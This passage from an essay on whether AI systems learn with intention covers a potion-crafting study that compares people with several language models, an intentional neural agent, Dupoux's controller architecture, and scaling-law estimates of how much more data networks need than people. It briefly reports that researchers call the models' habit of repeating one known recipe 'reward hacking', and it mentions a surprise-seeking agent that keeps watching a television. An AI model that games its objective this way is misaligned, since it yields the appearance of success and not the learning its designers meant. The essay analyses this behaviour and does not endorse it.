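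Each of the six potions has a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a certain order, and some recipes use other potions as ingredients. A random guess is right once in 12 tries for a short recipe and once in 24 for a long one. After a practice round with assigned potions, the player has six blocks of 24 trials. On each trial, the player chooses a potion to make, picks the ingredients, and sees whether the flask fills. The player then takes a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones, whose recipes the player could work out from the others.

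The 175 people had played the game in an earlier study. They received no extra money or course credit for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely their own choice. Five models each played a text version 50 times. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in this first comparison. Centaur is a model that other researchers finetuned on psychology experiments to behave like people.

| Player | Correct while choosing freely (%) | Correct on the test (%) | Correct on new potions (%) | Chose the same potion again (%) | Variety of goals |
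|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 64 | 15 | 54 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 99 | 9 | 53 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 22 | 4 | 93 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 16 | 6 | 93 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68 | 19 | 10 | 94 | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26 | 17 | 4 | 35 | 1.41 |

The last column is the entropy of the player's choices. It would be zero for someone who always made the same potion, and about 1.79 for someone who made all six equally often.

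GPT-5 typically found one recipe and repeated it. Its median score was 100 percent when it chose freely and 17 percent on the test, the score of a player who knows one potion out of six. Qwen behaved similarly, and both models strongly preferred short recipes. Molinaro and colleagues call repeating a known recipe reward hacking, which seems harsh, since the models' instructions never asked them to learn every recipe. But the people had no incentive to learn them all either, and most kept trying new potions, then cycled through the ones they knew as if rehearsing.

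Claude had a different problem. The potion it chose most often was always the first on the list, and it kept choosing that potion even though it hardly ever got it right. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game the same, Claude's success rate rose from 7 to 45 percent. The other models' success rates changed much less.

Gemini explored widely and learned all six recipes, so language models don't always focus on one potion. But its 50 runs varied less than the people did. People often tried combinations in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, which makes it easier to remember what they have tried. No model did this nearly as often, even when the researchers cut its record of past trials to imitate a limited memory.

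Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen played again, and this time they could reason before each choice. All three made the right potion more often, and Gemini and Qwen also chose more varied goals. GPT-5 got 99 percent of its free choices right, but its variety of goals fell to 0.04 and its test score reached only 32 percent. Qwen improved more, doubling its test score to 38 percent and raising its variety to 0.73. Gemini scored 100 percent on the test and switched between potions more often than people do. Asking the models to act as university students earning course credit changed little, except that Gemini went through the full set of potions about ten times, compared with twice for the average person.

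The researchers also had a later model, GPT-5.4, play the game on a website like the one people had used. It made the right potion 27 percent of the time and scored 18 percent on the test. It often repeated choices even when they failed. These results don't show that the newer model was worse at choosing goals, because it also had to read and operate a screen.

None of these models stored what it learned in its weights. Each prompt included the record of earlier trials, even during the test, so a model that had once made a potion could look up the recipe. The test therefore measured mainly whether the models had explored, while for people it also measured memory, and Gemini's 99 percent should not count as better memory. Gemini would have known none of the recipes in a new conversation. Gaven and colleagues' agent kept what it practised, but it chose its goals by a formula. Neither study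 included a model that chose as widely as Gemini and then trained on the results.

### An agent with beliefs and desires

The potion game shows what a model chooses, but not whether a goal inside the model leads to the choice. In *A neural dynamic network drives an intentional agent that autonomously learns beliefs*, Tekülve and Schöner (2020) instead built goals into their network. They followed the philosopher John Searle, who distinguishes states meant to fit the world, such as beliefs, from states meant to make the world fit them, such as desires. Their network has separate parts for both kinds of state, as well as for perception, memory and intentions.

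The network controls a simulated robot that moves along a line past buckets of paint and coloured canvases. A desire is a goal of seeing a canvas of a certain colour. A belief is a rule with three parts: the paint colour, the canvas colour and the resulting colour. The rules are arbitrary, so the robot can't work them out from how real paints mix.

Suppose the robot puts purple paint on a blue canvas, and the canvas turns yellow. By then the bucket is out of sight and the blue has gone, but the network has kept all three colours in its working memory. The change of colour makes it check whether an existing belief matches. If none does, an unused node, a small unit of the network, becomes active, and its links to the colours change according to

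$$\frac{dl}{dt} = -\eta\, r\, \sigma(b)\,\big(l - \sigma(u)\big).$$

Here $l$ is the strength of a link, $\sigma(b)$ is the activity of the belief node, and $\sigma(u)$ is the activity of a colour. The signal $r$ is zero except for a short time after the network has found a complete rule to store, so the links don't change at other times. While $r$ is on, links to the active colours grow towards 1 and links to the other colours stay near 0. The learning rate $\eta$ is high enough to store the rule after one experience.

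When the robot later has a desire for yellow, the network activates a belief that predicts yellow, which makes the robot look for the right paint and canvas. In one demonstration, a belief predicted blue but the canvas turned cyan. The mismatch deactivated the belief, and the network stored a new one. It kept the old belief too, but it has no way to record which is more reliable. It also can't guard against flukes, because it stores a new rule after a single observation.

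Tekülve and Schöner say that their toy world is too simple for a quantitative evaluation to be worthwhile, and that the robot's desires are "imposed from the outside". A more important limit for intentional learning is that the robot doesn't set out to learn. It paints because it has a desire for a yellow canvas, and it learns a rule whenever a canvas changes colour, whether or not the rule will ever be useful. Its learning is a by-product of its work, as it was for the pupils with their maps. A learner with explicit beliefs and desires is therefore not intentional unless it also has a desire to find things out. The researchers mention adding such a desire as a possible extension.

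### A controller that decides how to learn

Dupoux and colleagues want to combine these abilities in one architecture. Its System A learns from observation, as a language model does in pretraining, and its System B learns from action, as in reinforcement learning. System A's predictions can save System B from having to try everything in the real world, and errors in those predictions can serve as a reward for exploring. System B can turn the eyes or move the body to get better data for System A.

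System M, the controller, decides which of them is active and where their data comes from. It receives a few simple signals $s$, such as uncertainty, prediction error, pain or the sight of a face, rather than processing images or sounds itself. It then uses a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ to choose an action $a$, such as starting to learn, replaying a memory or planning. A child copying an adult might first watch, then try the movement, notice that it failed and watch again.

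The controller's rules have to come from somewhere, and Dupoux and colleagues propose an outer loop modelled on evolution:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\, B_0{:}B_K), \qquad (A_0, B_0, M) = \text{Init}(\phi),$$

$$(A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{environment}).$$

Like genes, the parameters $\phi$ determine the controller $M$ and the starting state of $A$ and $B$. During its "life", the agent changes $A$ and $B$ through experience, but $M$ stays the same. At the end, $\mathcal{L}$ scores the whole life, and the outer loop adjusts $\phi$ for the next one. SEAL also has two loops, but its outer loop improves only how a model writes its notes.

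This would take an enormous amount of computation, because each simulated life gives the outer loop just one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives, each with millions of experiences, or trillions of experiences in total. The systems also depend on one another. System A needs data from useful actions, System B needs a good description of the world, and System M needs reliable signals from both.

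Parts of the design already exist. MuZero, for example, learned to predict the consequences of its moves in Go and used the predictions to plan. Other programs replay the experiences they predicted least accurately, or calculate when more planning is worthwhile. Curiosity rewards have worked in video games but have few applications in robotics. Nobody has built a controller that combines all of these, and the researchers call their design a blueprint. They think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away.

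Keeping the controller fixed for life is a doubtful choice, because people learn new ways of learning, as the student does when she changes how she takes notes after a bad exam. Dupoux and colleagues admit that their choice may seem extreme, but reply that a fixed controller could still direct attention to teachers and trigger learning from what they say, so that the agent learns study methods in its other two systems.

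### Drives that someone else installed

All these agents get their drives from their designers, but that doesn't show that they only pursue other people's goals, because people didn't choose their basic drives either. Dupoux and colleagues point out that evolution selected animals for reproduction, while the animals themselves often pursue substitutes such as exploration and play. The student never decided to be curious or to dislike being ill, and she would have no goals if those that originated outside her didn't count as hers.

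Engineers install a drive for reasons of their own, whereas evolution has no purposes. But if two agents were identical in every detail, except that engineers designed one and an unplanned evolutionary search produced the other, they would take up the same questions and learn the same things. It would be odd to say that only the evolved one was learning on purpose. What engineers do later matters more. If they changed the reward every time an agent took up a subject they disliked, its choices would last only as long as the engineers approved of them.

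An installed drive also doesn't always serve the purpose it was installed for. Dupoux and colleagues give the example of addiction in animals. A simple example in machines is an agent driven to seek surprise that keeps using a television to surprise itself. But a drive that fails in this way is hardly a better sign that the agent has purposes of its own.

Gaven and colleagues' agent has a drive that gives it particular goals, such as growing a plant. A goal guides what the agent practises, and the agent moves on when it stops improving. In that limited sense the goal is its own. But a formula determines when the agent moves on, and it can't give up a goal for any other reason. The student, by contrast, can stop reading about resistance because she needs to sleep, or finish a dull chapter because she wants to become a doctor.

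Colas and colleagues imagine an agent that decides to learn about knitting so that it can make a friend a pullover for his birthday. If the friend turned out to be allergic to wool, the agent would have a reason to change what it learns. Gaven and colleagues' agent seeks skills but has no further use for them. Tekülve and Schöner's robot does have a use for knowledge, but it never seeks it out.

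## Does the lack of intention explain why networks need so much data?

Companies train language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If people get by on less because they choose what to study and work on it for a reason, a network that learned with intention might need much less data too. But people also differ from networks in their evolutionary history, their senses, the size of their brains and the way their brains learn, and each of these could explain part of the difference in how much data they need.

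### How large the gap is

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay of June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million words},$$

which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, and calls the difference close to a millionfold. That is a little high for most of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times an adult's total, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and only 200 trillion would be a million times. Developers of open models have reported training on between 15 and 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times as many as an adult takes in, so 100,000 is a reasonable round figure.

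The two learners don't end up with the same knowledge, though. In his June 2026 essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen points out that even a mediocre language model knows about more subjects than any one person. Some of those trillions of tokens go toward breadth that no adult has. He also thinks that networks learn about as well as people in many narrower comparisons, such as when they train on as much text as a child encounters or learn an unfamiliar language from a book. Sample efficiency is how much data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and nobody has measured the 100,000-fold gap at equal skill.

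### What a larger network would save

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion weights. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times larger. Larger networks learn more from each token, so size might explain why people need so little text. Patel replies that even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten.

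His argument uses a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

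Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget, one percent more weights means about one percent fewer tokens. The extra weights lower the size term by $\alpha$ percent, and the missing tokens raise the data term by $\beta$ percent. At the best split, the gain equals the loss:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The size term is then $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. In an infinitely large network, the size term disappears, so the data term can grow to $1+\beta/\alpha$ times its old value before the total loss gets any worse. If $D_\infty$ is the amount of data this network needs, then

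$$\frac{D}{D_\infty} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With the published constants, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$, the infinite network needs about 12 percent of the data, a reduction by a factor of 8.5, so Patel's "factor of ~10" is close. By the same reasoning, a network only 20 times larger saves less data.

Other constants don't make the saving much larger. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published graph and found that the first fit had stopped too early. Their corrected constants give a saving of 7.1 times. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the formula wrongly treats size and data as independent, so they raise the sum of the two terms to a power. This leaves the formula for the saving unchanged, since two networks with equal losses still have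 equal sums. Their exponents give a saving of about 7.7 times for one collection of training runs and only 2.7 times for another.

The choice of starting network matters more. Patel assumes a network with the best balance of size and data, but companies often train smaller networks for much longer because they are cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 8B, the model trained on Wikipedia with Active Reading, has eight billion weights and was originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, its size term is 0.173 and its data term is 0.032. An infinitely large network could match its loss with about 170 times less data, but those 90 billion tokens are still 450 times what an adult hears and reads.

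All of these figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the range of Hoffmann and colleagues' networks, which had at most about 16 billion weights and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight had losses far higher than the formula predicts. An infinitely large network would have even fewer tokens per weight, so with ordinary training, the real saving could be smaller than 8.5.

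Using this loss to compare networks with people is also problematic. According to Branwen, even GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, seems better than people at predicting the next token, so people aren't ahead by that measure. Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve, but we can use the formula only to estimate how much data a network needs to match another network's predictions, not how much it would need to reason like an adult.

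### Learning more from the same text

The formula also describes only one way of training, in which a network sees mostly new text. Until recently, developers had little reason to look for a better way, because computing power was scarcer than text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be Patel's figure for an adult, but set no limit on computing power.

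Repeating the text many times or enlarging the network helped at first, but the network then memorised the text and got worse at predicting new text. Stronger *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, prevented this. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. Kim and colleagues then trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one larger network.

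| Training on 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saved compared with the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, best size and number of repetitions | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large network | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| The same, with infinitely many networks averaged | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best group actually trained, five networks with 1.4 billion weights each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving from a similar method, with a group of networks trained on 100 million tokens.

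None of this involved intention, so part of the gap comes from how developers chose to train networks, but only a small part. If the 5.17-fold saving came on top of the 8.5-fold saving from infinite size, the combined saving would be about 44-fold, which would shrink a 100,000-fold gap only to a little over 2,000-fold.

A different learning algorithm might need much less data. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play by building a model of the game, planning inside it and going back over old experience. It beat the human comparison score in 15 of them. It did very badly in some others, especially those where a player has to explore a large space for a long time before earning any points. The brain could also have a better learning rule than gradient descent, but Branwen notes that the brain-like rules researchers have proposed so far do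 no better, and often do worse.

Networks are poor at latent learning, so they may have to see a fact in many forms before they can use it freely. This would also raise the amount of text they need, even if they chose all of it themselves.

### Evolution and the senses

Perhaps evolution did the pretraining for people, since a newborn is the product of hundreds of millions of years of it, whereas a network starts with random weights. Patel answers that the genome is too small. He puts it at three gigabytes, of which one or two percent codes for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The genome actually holds only about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about three billion letters and each is one of four, which takes two bits to store.

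This rules out our inheriting anything like a trained network's weights, but we could still inherit a few compact biases that greatly reduce how much experience we need. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning. To test how much people rely on prior knowledge, Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple video game, then disguised its objects so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or dangerous spikes. The time people took rose from under two minutes to over 20. Much of this knowledge comes from childhood rather than from genes, but either way a network that starts without it has to learn it from the game.

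Patel writes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. That experience should be counted, but it can't be the only thing networks lack, because no existing algorithm can spend the equivalent of 16 years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, and then learn to drive in 20 hours.

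Patel also thinks that evolution can't explain why a trained model needs so much help with each additional skill. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, he writes, but a pretrained model does. Companies do hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single kind of work, and a model may try each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. This is a better comparison than the one from birth, because both learners already know a lot. But it is based on an impression of the industry, not a measurement of how much help a person and a model need to reach the same standard. A model can also often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once in a prompt, though it has far more trouble retaining what it read.

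If sensory input is counted as well as words, a child has a larger data set than a network trained on 40 trillion tokens. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated that the human retina sends the brain about ten million bits a second. Over 200 million waking seconds, roughly the first 12 years of life, that comes to 250 terabytes, about three times as much as the tokens take up at two bytes each.

But most of those bits are nearly useless for learning, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Branwen adds that training models on images as well as text hasn't changed how fast they improve with more data. Patel points to deaf and blind people, who miss a large share of this sensory information but are just as intelligent as everyone else. He also argues that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading manage with far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

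His example is strong evidence against any explanation that depends on vision or hearing in particular. It is weaker evidence against one that depends on the senses in general, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves around, and a deaf child still sees. A deaf child whose family signs fluently also may not receive much less language than a hearing child. The senses probably help a child learn what words mean, which a network has to work out from other words, but a comparison in bits greatly exaggerates their contribution.

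### Data collected and text generated

Patel's 200 million tokens include only the words that reached a person from outside, not what they said to themselves while studying. The student with the biology chapter may have explained resistance to herself five times, but the chapter counts only once. To compare her with a network that also studies, we have to distinguish between *collected* data, which comes from the world, and text that the learner *generates*.

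A method can save collected data while using more text in total, so counting every token alike would make it look wasteful. Kim and colleagues had a network with 300 million weights write text without any prompt, then trained a new network of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new network's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single network of that size trained on the original text alone. It trained on many more tokens, but none of the added text was newly collected. Active Reading went further and turned Wikipedia into a trillion tokens of study material.

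A network's data efficiency can also look better than it is. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) measures the value of synthetic text in Kim and colleagues' setting, but the text comes from an outside model that has already learned from its own collected data. Some of what that model knows can reach the student network through the text it writes. A fair count of the student's data has to include the outside model's data, just as we would count a tutor's explanations among the words a student hears. An experiment meant to measure what a network gains from its own studying should have that network write the text.

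### Could choosing well close the gap?

Of all these explanations, choice is the closest to intention. Branwen writes that active learning, in which the learner picks its own examples, "could account for the entire gap" in theory. The rule about small and large circles shows how. To narrow the boundary down to a millionth of the original range, a learner who always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs 20 examples, because $2^{-20}$ is about a millionth. With random examples, it takes about two million to get the average width that low, a 100,000-fold difference that is as large as the gap itself.

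Most things are harder to learn than a single boundary, though. The saving depends on questions that split the remaining possibilities in half and answers that are always right. When Markant and Gureckis made the rule depend on two features, people gained little from choosing their own examples. A child learning to talk has even less control, since other people decide most of what she hears.

Branwen doubts that children choose their data well in any case. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and they seem to explore a game or a computer largely at random. An adult who thought about what to try next would learn much faster. These are everyday observations, and a child might learn something new from the tenth viewing of a video, such as the structure of a sentence. Still, hundreds of viewings are hard to reconcile with the idea that children need little data because they choose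 it carefully.

People learn much of their language without intending to, which is another reason to doubt that intention explains why networks need more data. Infants pick out words from speech long before they could plan to study them, and people learn much of their later vocabulary from conversations and stories they follow for other reasons. If intention were the main reason people need so little data, they should need enormous amounts for whatever they learn incidentally. In the psychology experiments, trying to remember certain words or explaining a text to oneself improved people's scores enough to matter in a classroom, but nothing in those results suggests that intention reduces the data people need by a factor of thousands.

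Intention therefore probably explains little of the gap in basic language and general knowledge. It could explain more of the gap in later skills, where a learner already knows enough to ask a good question, and where Patel thinks models are at their worst. Because savings multiply, a sensible way to express the share of a gap $G$ that a saving $S$ explains is

$$\frac{\log S}{\log G}.$$

If learning with intention let a network learn from a tenth of the data, it would explain a fifth of a 100,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. If it halved the data needed, it would explain about 6 percent.

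To measure $S$, researchers could write a large library about an invented subject, such as the medicine of a fictional planet, so that the model doesn't already know the material. Three copies of one pretrained model would study the library until they passed the same exam, and the researchers would count how many of its words each copy used. The first copy would get documents at random. The second would get documents chosen by a program to cover whatever the copy was least certain about. The third would have a purpose, such as curing a particular disease, and would set its own questions, choose its own reading and decide when to move on. All three would write their own study notes, with the same limit on length, and train on them. The exam would have to cover both the disease and the rest of the subject, in case the third copy's purpose made it neglect everything else.

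A fourth model would receive exactly the documents that the third had chosen, as in Markant and Gureckis's experiment. It would have to be trained differently beforehand, because an identical copy trained in the same way on the same text would learn the same things. If the fourth model needed many more documents than the third, the third model's choices must have worked because they fitted what it in particular didn't know.

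A test of whether intention explains the gap should have people study the same library as the model. Some would choose their own reading for a purpose, while others would check random pages for spelling mistakes without knowing that an exam was coming. If the second group still needed thousands of times fewer words than the model given random documents, most of the human advantage would have to come from something other than intention.
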